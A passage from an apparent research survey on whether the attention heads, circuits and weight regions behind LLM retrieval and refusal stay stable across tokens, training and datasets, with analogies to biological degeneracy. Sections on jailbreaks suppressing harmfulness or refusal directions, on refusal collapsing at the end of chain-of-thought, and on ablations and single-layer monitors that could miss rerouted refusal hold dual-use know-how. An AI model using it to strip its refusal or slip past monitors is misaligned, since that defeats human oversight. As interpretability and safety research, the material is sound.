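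If the active heads changed unpredictably, they would be hard to protect or monitor. Lin and colleagues found that a model's hidden state, the vector at the latest token after the last layer, contains a good deal of information about the active heads. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combination of hidden-state values and the weighted combination of head scores that correlate most strongly. The correlation was 0.966 for head scores at the same step, 0.931 for the next step and 0.915 for the step after that.

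They suggest that the model plans its retrieval ahead of time. A simpler explanation may be that the needle always has the same form, so a hidden state that indicates how much of the answer the model has written would also indicate roughly what comes next. The correlations also describe only the best-matched pattern across the heads, so many individual heads may still be hard to predict.

Lin and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict which individual heads were active from the hidden state. On answers it had not seen, it achieved an F1 score of 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. The hidden state comes from the end of the pass, after the heads at that step have run, so the network was detecting activity that had already happened.

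They then repeated the work on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require a model to combine several facts from a text. Since the answer may not repeat any of the words in those facts, they replaced the copying rule with a score based on attention:

S(*t*, *h*) = attention of *h* to the supporting facts / attention of *h* to the eligible context

The eligible context leaves out the most recent tokens and the first few, which often attract heavy attention regardless of their content. Heads that score above a threshold count as active. The main results held up. The high-scoring heads changed during the answer, masking them did more damage than masking static or random heads, and the hidden state still predicted the scores fairly well. This replication avoids part of the earlier circularity because the score doesn't depend on which token the model generates.

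A practical test on the same questions compares changing and fixed lists of heads more fairly. The model had to answer with most of the text hidden, and a few of its heads determined which passages it could see. Lin and colleagues chose those heads either from the trained network's predictions or from a fixed list, so neither method could use the token about to appear.

With five heads, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 0.559 using predicted heads and 0.510 using static ones, compared with about 0.37 for random heads. Prediction raised the scores of three other models by 0.005 to 0.019, but Llama-3.2-3B scored lower with predicted heads (0.499) than with static ones (0.539). When Lin and colleagues used ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.388 for predicted heads, 0.377 for static heads and 0.381 for a fresh random selection each time. They attribute the decline to including heads that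 weren't retrieving anything. Choosing heads to suit the moment helped much less here than the masking experiment would suggest.

### Where the changes happen

Go and Park (2026) found in *PeekKV* that the changes are concentrated at certain points in the text. A model stores vectors for all earlier tokens so that its attention heads can refer back to them, and some heads need more of these vectors than others. To save memory, Go and Park wanted to predict which heads would need them during the answer.

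They scored each head by how strongly it attended to any one position in the prompt, again leaving out the start and the most recent tokens. They summed these scores over the whole answer to rank the heads, and checked how well the scores at a single early token predicted that ranking in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For the last token of the prompt, the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.58, where 1 means the same order. For the next token, the first of the answer, it was 0.77.

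Programming tasks were an exception, with a correlation of only 0.41 at the first token of the answer, because answers tend to begin with formatting. Go and Park separated format tokens, such as punctuation and programming keywords, from content tokens, such as names and values. On the programming benchmark, about five format tokens came before the first content token, where the correlation rose to 0.77. They conclude that the important heads shift between reading the prompt and writing the answer, and again at format tokens, but stay fairly stable from one content token to the next.

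Go and Park's result is compatible with the rapid turnover that Lin and colleagues found. Go and Park compare single tokens with a ranking for the whole answer, and their score is high for heads that attend strongly to any part of the prompt. A head can therefore stay high in that ranking even if it is the right head for copying at only some tokens.

When Go and Park cut Llama-3.1-8B's store to 3% of its full size and tested the model on long documents, accuracy depended on the token at which they measured the heads. It was 81.1% with the first content token and 61.0% with the first token of any kind. But a list that adapts to each input isn't always better than a fixed one. In 10 of 12 task categories, a fixed list identified the important heads more accurately than an existing method that measures attention while the model reads the prompt.

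This matters for safety research because many searches for refusal heads and directions take measurements at the last token of the prompt. Go and Park did not test refusal, but if it behaves like attention to a document, those measurements would not reliably identify the heads that matter later in the answer.

### Circuits that take position into account

Searches for circuits have the same problem. Most automatic methods add up the importance of each connection over all the tokens of a prompt, so the circuit contains the same connections at every token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this distorts the results in GPT-2 small, on the same two-name task that Franco studied.

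They measured two errors that pooling across tokens can cause. One is cancellation, where positive and negative effects offset each other. To see how often it matters, they ranked connections by the size of their effects regardless of sign, then ranked them again after letting opposite effects cancel across tokens. Of the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used a single method on different subsets of the data.

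They also checked how often small effects at many tokens outrank a large effect at one. Ranking connections by their largest effect at any token, instead of their total effect, changed 17.5% of the top 1%, compared with 3.6% for the control. So averaging over tokens gets most of the strongest connections right but about one in six wrong. That may be good enough for finding out roughly how a model performs a task, but it is a substantial error rate for a list of parts to protect.

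Haklay and colleagues then scored each connection separately at each token, using the familiar slope approximation:

score of a connection ≈ change in the sender's output × slope of the measured result with respect to the receiver's input

Both terms are vectors, and their product is a dot product. To combine prompts of different lengths, they had a language model divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as "subject" or "start year", and added up the scores within each span. The resulting circuits matched the full model's output with far fewer connections. On a task where the model must give a year later than the one in the prompt, the reduction was several orders of magnitude. Some of the reduction comes from how they count connections, since an ordinary circuit has to include a connection at every token even if the model needs it at only one.

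Their tasks also included one on gender bias in how models interpret pronouns, which is the closest of the tasks to safety. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has since applied the method to language models that grade text.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

None of the token-by-token evidence so far is about refusal. The counts of active heads come from copying and question answering, the early-token rankings from attention to a prompt, and the position-aware circuits from grammar, dates and pronouns. Researchers who study refusal have mostly measured directions at a few chosen tokens. These measurements can show that a model represents different things at different tokens, but not which heads are responsible at each one.

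The clearest example involves two tokens that are close together. Chat models receive a user's request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the request to mark the end of the user's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. At both tokens, the model has processed the full request, so it has the same information about it. They chose these tokens because removing the template's closing tokens made models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

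Zhao and colleagues located the cluster of activations for harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster for harmless requests that it accepted, both at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the harmful cluster at the last token of the request, but closer to the harmless cluster at the last token of the template. Harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the harmless cluster at the first of these tokens and to the harmful cluster at the second. So the activations were grouped by harmfulness at the last token of the request and by whether the model would refuse at the last token of the template. Among the neighbouring tokens they checked, only the last token of the request showed the grouping by harmfulness.

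The two tokens also yield different directions. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request can make a model refuse it.

To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

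A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post about the same research, objected that "No" is an answer to this question, not a refusal to answer it. The researchers replied that they named the refusal direction for its effect, which is to make the model produce words of refusal, and that it may not represent the idea of declining. This doesn't weaken their case for a separate harmfulness direction, but it makes the meaning of the refusal direction less clear.

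The choice of token affects which safety-relevant parts a researcher finds. Eswar and colleagues, for example, tested refusal at the last position of the prompt. If the pattern holds in their models, a test there would tend to find parts that shape the decision to refuse and miss parts that register harm.

*HARC* (2026) extends the study of the harmfulness and refusal directions to answer tokens. In its experiments, jailbreaks worked by suppressing one of these directions while the model processed the prompt, and which one depended on the kind of attack. But when a model went on to write harmful content, its activations reflected the harm as it wrote, even if they had not done so for the request. Checking only the prompt would miss those cases. The proposed defence trains the model to link the two directions at both prompt and answer tokens.

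### Refusal in models that reason first

Chat models that answer immediately have little opportunity to change course. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) cite *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) for the finding that safety training mainly affects the probabilities of the first few output tokens. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so the decision to refuse could form at any of hundreds of tokens.

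Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked refusal through the chain of thought. They trained a probe on the last-token activations from 256 examples to predict whether a model would refuse, then applied it at every token. In models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and levelled off at a high value. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed sequence that closes the reasoning section, and the model complied. Models with stronger safety training, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

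The probe may be unreliable on tokens unlike those it was trained on, and the fixed closing sequence could itself cause the drop. But the same sequence produced no such drop for harmless requests, and cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more frequent.

Yin and colleagues then looked for the heads responsible. At the point of the drop, they fed each head's output to the probe separately. Most heads had little effect, but a small number, mostly in the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 had given harmful answers to 31–32% of the requests in one benchmark. Disabling the 3% of heads that pushed hardest against refusal brought that rate below 10%. Yin and colleagues note that disabling heads can damage other abilities, and that disabling many can make the output collapse.

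Of these studies, this one comes closest to identifying the parts that affect refusal at a particular token, but it doesn't establish whether those parts change. Yin and colleagues scored the heads only at the drop, so the suppressing heads may become active there, or they may suppress refusal throughout but be outweighed by other heads until the end. Their formula for disabling a head also reduces its output at every token, so the improvement could come from the reduction earlier in the reasoning.

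Work by Yamaguchi and colleagues suggests that the earlier text matters a great deal. They had four reasoning models each write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, and then five answers to each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with one another much more than answers to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning affected the decision.

They next selected prompts for which the outcome depended almost entirely on the reasoning, and regenerated the rest of the text from successive points in that reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome was settled gradually. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it was often settled by the end of the first sentence. For one prompt about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 continuations when the reasoning began with "someone is asking me how". When it began with "I'm trying to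 figure out how someone might", the model nearly always complied.

Yin and colleagues studied the same DeepSeek model and found that its refusal signal stayed strong until the last few tokens. The two results seem to conflict, since a decision made in the first sentence shouldn't need reversing at the end. They may be compatible if the heads that suppress refusal attend to the first sentence as the reasoning ends, and its wording determines how strongly they act. The studies also used different prompts, as Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately chose ones that the model might either refuse or answer. Researchers could test whether the heads depend on the first sentence by changing only that sentence and measuring what the heads attend to and add to the residual stream at the closing tokens.

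## The view that parts vary while the function stays the same

Different attention heads may do the same job at different tokens. Some researchers therefore look for stability in what a model does, and expect the parts that do it to be partly interchangeable. If they are right, the turnover in heads that Lin and colleagues measured is real but less worrying than it looks. A developer would then learn more by testing whether the function persists when the heads change than by keeping a list of heads.

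Biologists call this degeneracy. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally, in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), defined it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output, and argued that it occurs throughout biology. The standard example is the genetic code, in which several codons (groups of three DNA letters) can specify the same amino acid. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* credits Edelman with demonstrating degeneracy in the immune system before extending the idea to the brain.

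### Degeneracy and redundancy

*Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* uses "redundancy" in one common sense, to mean having several identical parts for one function. An aircraft with two identical hydraulic pumps has redundancy, while one that a pilot can steer with either the rudder or uneven engine thrust has degeneracy, because different parts can do the same job. The difference matters for safety because whatever disables one pump may well disable the other, while a fault in the rudder doesn't affect the engines.

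Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, use redundancy in a different sense, to mean inefficiency. Being able to lift a cup with either hand is degeneracy, and using both hands when one would do is redundancy. They assume that the brain works by inferring the hidden causes of what it senses. It starts with a prior belief P(*s*) about each possible cause *s*, and after an observation it holds a posterior belief Q(*s*). Then:

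degeneracy = −Σ Q(*s*) ln Q(*s*)

redundancy = Σ Q(*s*) ln [Q(*s*) / P(*s*)]

Degeneracy is the entropy of the posterior belief, which is high when many causes could explain the same outcome. Redundancy is the distance from the prior belief to the posterior, measured with the same divergence as the Ships score.

Suppose someone knows that a friend lifted a cup but not with which hand, and thinks both equally likely. Degeneracy is ln 2, or 0.69, and redundancy is zero if the prior belief was also 50:50. If the observer then learns that it was the right hand, degeneracy falls to zero and redundancy rises to 0.69. Had the observer given the right hand a 90% chance from the start, because it was nearer the cup, redundancy would be only 0.11. The two measures are linked:

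redundancy = cost − degeneracy, where cost = −Σ Q(*s*) ln P(*s*)

Sajid and colleagues tried the measures on a simulated brain that had to repeat words such as "red" and "blue". They had given it a useless extra state for the past tense "read", which sounds the same as "red". When they disconnected that state, average redundancy fell from 5.63 to 1.75, while degeneracy fell only from 1.98 to 1.34. Some of the drop may be due to learning, because the higher figures come from runs of 500 trials in which the simulated brain was still learning the task, and the lower ones from 10 trials after it had learned.

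When they simulated brain damage by disrupting connections both within and between regions, the model predicted its sensory input far less accurately, yet degeneracy rose from 1.34 to 4.30. It rose because the model had become less certain about causes, although it had gained no new ways to do the task. Counting the routes to a refusal in a language model therefore requires a different measure. They also point out that degeneracy depends on the task and that researchers can't infer it from anatomical connections alone. By the same reasoning, a language model's weights would not be enough to show which of its heads can do the same job on a given prompt.

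### Different circuits with the same output

Much of neuroscientists' interest in degeneracy comes from work on a small group of neurons that helps run a crustacean's stomach. The neurons fire in bursts, one type after another, in a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit. They simplified it to three model cells, merging two types of neuron that are electrically coupled, and varied the cells' properties and the strengths of their connections. Widely different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

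*Brain's Best Kept Secret* notes that recordings from living animals also show the same rhythm despite differences in structure. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich were more critical of the conclusion that real circuits vary this much, and questioned whether a database of simulations is suitable for testing it.

These differences are between individual animals. The closest equivalent in AI is a group of separately trained models, like those that Bali and colleagues compared. Comparing them provides little evidence about whether a single model switches parts between tokens.

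The same limit applies to most of the evidence from people. People can read a familiar word aloud in at least two ways, by sounding it out or by recognising it whole. In *Inter-subject variability in the use of two different neuronal networks*, Seghier, Lee and colleagues (2008) scanned 43 skilled readers as they read the same familiar words. Some showed more activity in left frontal regions and the front of a left-hemisphere area involved in recognising words, while others showed more in a right parietal region and the back of that area. In *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience*, Pluck (2023) describes another study that found four patterns of activity among people who did equally well on a range of reading tests.

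Pluck concludes from this that a group average may not resemble anyone in the group. If half of the group reads by one route and half by another, the average will show both routes at moderate strength. A static set of attention heads could be a similar composite.

*Individual Differences in the Neural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Single Word Reading* cites researchers who think readers differ less than this. They argue that people rely on essentially the same reading system across very different scripts, and even in braille.

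There is less evidence that one person uses several routes. *Degeneracy in the neurological model of auditory speech repetition* sorted participants into four groups by whether one region, another, both or neither drove activity in the motor cortex. When repeating words, one participant fell into one group three times and a different group once. But the researchers looked for such changes only across different tasks and different configurations of the regions, so they didn't show that anyone switched routes between identical trials.

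De Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, cite a clearer case. Sighted people wore blindfolds and trained intensively in braille for five days. The researchers confirmed with magnetic stimulation that, by the end, the participants' visual cortex was contributing to their sense of touch, which is a change within a person, although it took days.

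### Why there may be no necessary and sufficient area

Neuroscientists once hoped to find the brain area responsible for each mental function by using brain damage to show which areas were necessary and scans of healthy people to show which were sufficient. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) describes how degeneracy undermined that plan and led to the view that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for a function.

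If systems A and B are each sufficient for reading aloud, neither is necessary. The same is true of two model components when either one can perform a function alone.

A and B are also hard to discover. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, point out that if both systems are active in a healthy person, a scan can't show that either could do the job alone. Studies of patients can miss this too, because someone who has lost only A may still read normally. Price and Friston proposed alternating between the two methods, for example by scanning patients who have lost A to see what they use instead, and then looking for patients who have lost both.

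Even so, a function can depend on an area that cannot perform it alone. In the study with four patterns of activity, every reader used a region probably involved in recognising words and the part of the motor cortex that probably controls speech. The patterns differed mainly in the steps between these two. A system can therefore have interchangeable parts in the middle and fixed parts at either end. If refusal works like this, the fixed parts would be the best places for a monitor.

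### Explanations that depend on context

De Wit and Matheson argue that degeneracy is one of several reasons to stop looking for *the* function of a brain area. Many neuroscientists already think that an area contributes to different behaviours in different situations but always performs the same underlying computation. De Wit and Matheson call this view weak contextualism, and they defend a stronger claim, that the context also determines which computation the area performs.

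Their example is a piston in a truck. Normally it compresses fuel and air and passes the force of the explosion to the crankshaft. When the driver turns on the engine brake, the same piston uses power from the wheels to compress air, which slows the truck. The valves and the ignition, both outside the piston, determine which it does.

They also argue that the context determines what counts as a part. To explain a high five, one would treat the whole hand as a part, but to explain how someone feels a soft fabric, one might need to treat sections of individual fingers as separate parts. They cite brain scans in which the boundaries of functional areas shifted reproducibly with what participants were doing. They conclude that researchers should start with a behaviour in a particular context and ask which parts explain it, instead of starting with a part and asking what it does.

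A defender of weak contextualism could reply that the piston always does the same thing, converting between the pressure of a gas and the motion of a shaft. De Wit and Matheson answer that any abstract description could turn out to be wrong, because an area might support some unstudied behaviour that the description doesn't fit. That is a good reason never to be certain of a description, but it doesn't show that a correct one can't exist.

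An attention head in a transformer does have a context-independent description, because its weights are fixed. But a researcher can't determine from the weights alone what the head contributes to a refusal, since that depends on the head's input and on how later layers use its output. The strong claim is therefore false of a head's arithmetic but may well be true of its role.

### Copying common and rare words

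Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for something like degeneracy in language models by changing the input while keeping the task the same. Each prompt listed five words, a target word and ten distracting words, then repeated the first five. The model had to produce the target word next. In each of four conditions, all the words came from one band, based on how often they occur in the models' training text. In a fifth, control condition, the researchers drew words from all four bands, weighted by frequency.

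They tested five models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, from Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. They found each circuit with an automatic search that tries removing each connection between components and leaves it out if the model's output barely changes. They ran the search three times for each model and condition, on freshly sampled prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

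| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy kept by connections found in all five conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% | 97% |

In the larger models, circuits found on different word-frequency bands overlapped little. But circuits from two searches on the same band overlapped almost as little, so word frequency did not explain most of the difference. When either of two connections would do, the search removes one and keeps the other, and small differences between samples can determine which one it keeps. A researcher who ran one search on common words and one on rare words would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the model copies common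 and rare words in different ways.

Transfer efficiency measures whether the differences matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the core, the connections found in all five conditions, and added further connections from one band's circuit:

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the circuit's own condition

In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.010.

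They describe the added connections as specific to one band, but the additions probably include many connections that several bands share. In every model, the gain matches the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, and they report elsewhere that connections found in only one condition add a negligible amount. Shared connections would be expected to help on other bands. The test shows that whole circuits work nearly as well on other bands on average. It provides less evidence about the connections unique to one band, although only 1–2% of those turned up in all three searches, which suggests that most were noise.

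In the largest model, circuits found on common words also did worse on rare words than the average suggests. They were only 71.7% accurate, while circuits found on the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the two more common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words kept more connections. Even if that is the reason, a circuit found on common text would be incomplete for rare text.

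They also took the residual stream at the last token of one prompt, inserted it into another prompt and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. These figures come from the layer where this worked best, which was usually close to the end of the network. The stream there may already contain the answer, so the result is better evidence that models store the answer in a common form than that they reach it in the same way.

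To check that their methods could detect a difference, the researchers trained small transformers with two separate mechanisms. The models learned to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, disabling most of the attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, and disabling most of the feed-forward blocks impaired recall but not copying. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.211, and transfer efficiency was about zero. The methods can therefore distinguish two clearly different mechanisms, at least in small models built for the purpose. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models gave transfer efficiencies of 94–99%.

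Some of these findings support the view that a few fixed parts perform the function. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of copying belonged to the core. When the researchers kept every outgoing connection of the core's components, instead of only the selected ones, that model's accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%. The connections varied a great deal, but the components mattered more consistently. Most safety work lists heads or neurons, so those lists may be more stable than the overlap scores for connections suggest.

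Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the models settled on rare words later in the network, typically 78–90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61–72% for common words. A monitor that reads a single layer could therefore miss a computation that works the same way but finishes later. The researchers did not test whether the parts change from token to token, because their search makes one decision about each connection for the whole prompt.

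### Heads that change during training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had already found that the parts changed over the course of training while the function stayed stable. They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training and concentrated on the two-name task that Franco also studied.

In Pythia-160m, head 6 of layer 4 learned to copy the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, head 9 of layer 5 lost its ability to continue sequences, such as following "Thursday" with "Friday", just as head 0 of layer 11 got better at it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

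To find out whether the algorithm had changed, they divided it into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer attention away from it, and a final group copies the remaining name or suppresses the repeated one. For each step, they measured:

importance of a step = effect of ablating the heads for that step / effect of ablating everything that could influence the same point

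These ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, with no sudden shifts when individual heads changed roles. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues caution that the tasks were simple, that all the models came from one family, and that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms. Their work shows that a developer should not expect a list of heads to stay accurate after further training, even if the model's behaviour stays the same. It doesn't address changes from token to token.

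### Several routes or several descriptions

Researchers may find different circuits with equal accuracy for either of two reasons, which are easy to confuse. The model may have several routes to the same result, so it would still work if it lost one. Or it may have only one route, which researchers describe in different ways because their methods include different inessential connections each time. Other researchers have found in toy networks that several circuits can fit one behaviour perfectly.

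The way to tell them apart is to remove parts from more than one circuit at once. Suppose that circuits A and B overlap, and that each also has connections of its own:

| Connections removed from the full model | If there are two routes | If there is one route with two descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Those only in A | Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives |
| Those only in B | Behaviour survives | Behaviour survives |
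| Both sets together | Behaviour fails | Behaviour survives |

Removing either set alone can't settle the question. Researchers would also need to remove the same number of random connections, because a larger ablation might cause the failure through damage alone. They would need to account for parts that compensate only after an ablation, too.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did not run this experiment. They say their results directly support the claims that searches are unstable and circuits are not unique, but are only consistent with the model having separate routes. One of their checks counts against a completely separate backup. When they disabled a whole circuit and left the rest of the model intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to no more than 0.44% for the other six. Nothing outside the circuit could do the copying, unless false signals from the disabled connections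 overwhelmed a backup. The model could still have alternative routes that pass through the core.

If refusal has several routes, someone trying to remove it has to find them all, and a monitor attached to one route will miss refusals that use another. If it has one route that the published lists describe differently, a single well-chosen ablation could remove refusal altogether.

### Testing the function instead of the list

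If this view is right about refusal, repeated searches should produce different lists of heads, even with prompts of the same kind, but each list should still control refusal on the prompts used to find the others. A researcher could test this by finding one set of heads with requests about explosives and another with requests about self-harm, then using each set to switch refusal on and off for the other subject. If both sets work on both subjects, a low overlap score is no reason to think that the model handles the subjects differently. The model does handle them differently if each set works only on its own subject.

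Eswar and colleagues found something close to the predicted pattern. They made a model refuse by zeroing either of two sets of weights that barely overlapped. But both sets had been suppressing refusal, so the result doesn't show that refusal itself has interchangeable parts.

A developer who expects lists to vary can also combine several searches. In the larger Pythia models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core had lost. The strict core had kept only 14% in the largest model. Li and colleagues' rule, which keeps only the parts found in every set, could therefore discard much of what a function needs.

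The main objection to this view is that it may be impossible to refute. If two mechanisms differ, its defenders can always describe the function more loosely until both fit. De Wit and Matheson similarly complain that researchers have tried to cover the hippocampus's many roles with terms such as "pattern separation", which are so general that they could apply to much of the brain.

This objection also applies to the training study. At each checkpoint, the researchers chose whichever heads fitted the three steps at that point. They also counted the algorithm as broadly the same across model sizes, even though Pythia-160m lacked one type of head that the larger models used. That may be reasonable, but a stricter definition of the algorithm would have given a different answer.

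Researchers can guard against this by settling the description in advance and testing inputs on which rival mechanisms should behave differently. The readers in the study by Seghier and colleagues all read familiar words well, so their brain networks would look interchangeable on those words alone. Outside the scanner, 15 of them also read irregularly spelled words and invented ones. Their relative speed on the two kinds was related to which network they relied on more. The networks were equivalent for familiar words but apparently not for reading in general.

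"The model refuses" is an equally loose description. Judged only by whether the model refuses, the harmfulness and refusal directions that Zhao and colleagues identified are interchangeable. The researchers could separate their effects only by asking the model whether the request could cause harm.

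## Whether different inputs pick out different parts

To search for a model's safety-relevant parts, a developer has to choose a set of harmful requests. If different requests turn up different parts, the developer can't be sure which parts to protect. Li and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by running each of four published search methods on ten sets of requests. They concluded that current methods can't reliably identify a safety region that stays the same across datasets.

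The lists could differ because the model uses different parts for different requests, or because the search is too noisy to find the same parts twice. More data or a better method could reduce the noise, but neither would produce a single correct list if the parts change with the input.

### Four methods on ten datasets

Li and colleagues argue that a safety region should pass three tests. Altering it should change how safely the model behaves, the alteration should leave the model's other abilities intact, and every set of harmful requests should lead to the same region. Earlier studies had checked the first two to some extent but not the third.

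The four methods work at different scales. Wei and colleagues used two scores, SNIP and Wanda, to pick out the top few per cent of individual weights in each matrix. SafeNeuron works with whole rows or columns of weights. It measures how much removing each one changes the model's internal activations, and keeps those that consistently rank near the top across the requests. NLSR uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains pairs of small matrices and adds their products to the original weights, which stay fixed. It trains the small matrices for safety and keeps the largest 20% of their entries. SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers in the middle of the model.

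For SNIP, Wanda, SafeNeuron and NLSR, the first dataset was the one used in each method's original paper. The other nine were sampled from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful requests. Each dataset had 128 requests for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron and 2,000 for NLSR. Li and colleagues also ran each method on ordinary instructions to find a "utility region", then repeated the comparison after subtracting that region from every safety region.

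| Method | What it selects | Overlap of ten regions | Overlap after subtracting the utility region |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of weights | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries in LoRA matrices | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover three or four models per method and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cut-offs. The 0.01 score comes from NLSR on Mistral-7B and may have more to do with training than with safety. NLSR trains new matrices for each dataset. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so two runs could change the model in the same way through different entries.

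### Why ten regions overlap less than two

Because Li and colleagues count a part as shared only if it appears in all ten regions, each new dataset can only shrink the number of shared parts and enlarge the total. Suppose that a share *c* of every region is a common core, and that the rest of each region comes afresh from a pool so large that nothing in it turns up twice. For *n* regions of equal size:

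overlap = *c* / [*c* + *n*(1 − *c*)]

If the core makes up 70% of each region, two regions score 0.7/1.3, or 0.54, and ten score 0.7/3.7, or 0.19.

| Core's share of each region | Overlap of two regions | Overlap of ten regions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| 80% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Real regions don't have to follow this pattern, since a weight might appear in six of the ten. The core could then be smaller than the table suggests, but the regions would also share weights outside it. For ten regions of equal size with an overlap of 0.28, SNIP's lowest score, the core makes up between 30% and 80% of each region. Anywhere in that range, two regions must share at least 66% of their weights on average. This minimum occurs when every weight outside the core appears in exactly three regions. For Wanda's highest score of 0.72,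 the minimum is about 91%.

Random selection would produce far less overlap. The expected overlap is about 0.005 for two random selections of 1% of a model's weights, and about 10⁻¹⁹ for ten. Even NLSR's overlap of 0.01 is tens of thousands of times higher than the expected overlap for ten random selections of 20%.

Above-chance overlap is weak evidence that the regions are specific to safety, however. A Wanda score depends partly on the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so Wanda's regions would overlap substantially even if they had nothing to do with safety. Subtracting the utility region is meant to correct for this, and it reduces the overlap sharply. For SNIP on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one such subtraction reduced the overlap from 0.29 to 0.18.

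Li and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the safety-only regions are especially unstable. The fall shows that much of what the ten searches agree on also matters for ordinary language, but part of it comes from the arithmetic. If half of the 70% core also belongs to the utility region and none of the rest does, subtracting the utility region lowers the overlap from 0.19 to 0.10 (0.35/3.35), even though the remaining weights are as consistent as before.

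The results rule out a sharply bounded region that any reasonable dataset would recover in full. There could still be a stable core with a blurred edge, and Li and colleagues mention a region without a precise boundary as one possible explanation. They didn't test whether a region found with one dataset controls refusal on the requests in another, and they caution that their findings don't negate the effects the original papers demonstrated.

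### Similar requests and different subjects

If the regions differed because the requests did, ten very similar datasets should give nearly the same region. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and recalculated the overlap between their regions after subtracting the utility region. The overlap fell by only 3.3% when the last dataset added was one of the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples, but by 23.7% when it was the original paper's dataset. They conclude that the overlap doesn't converge, and that regions overlap less as the content of their datasets differs more.

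The final score is 0.19 whatever order the datasets are added in. Adding the one different dataset lowered the overlap by 23.7% to reach that score, so the other nine had an overlap of about 0.25 among themselves. Those nine came from one source and were almost identical in meaning, with similarities close to 1 between their average text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). So most of the disagreement was there before the different dataset was added, and a difference in content can't explain it.

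SafeNeuron's selection rule may be partly responsible. If "consistently" means on every request, and a neuron's misses are independent, then a neuron that ranks near the top for 99.9% of harmful requests has about an 82% chance of passing in a dataset of 200 requests, but only about a 14% chance of passing in all ten datasets. A search like this could miss most of a real safety region because its neurons occasionally rank lower.

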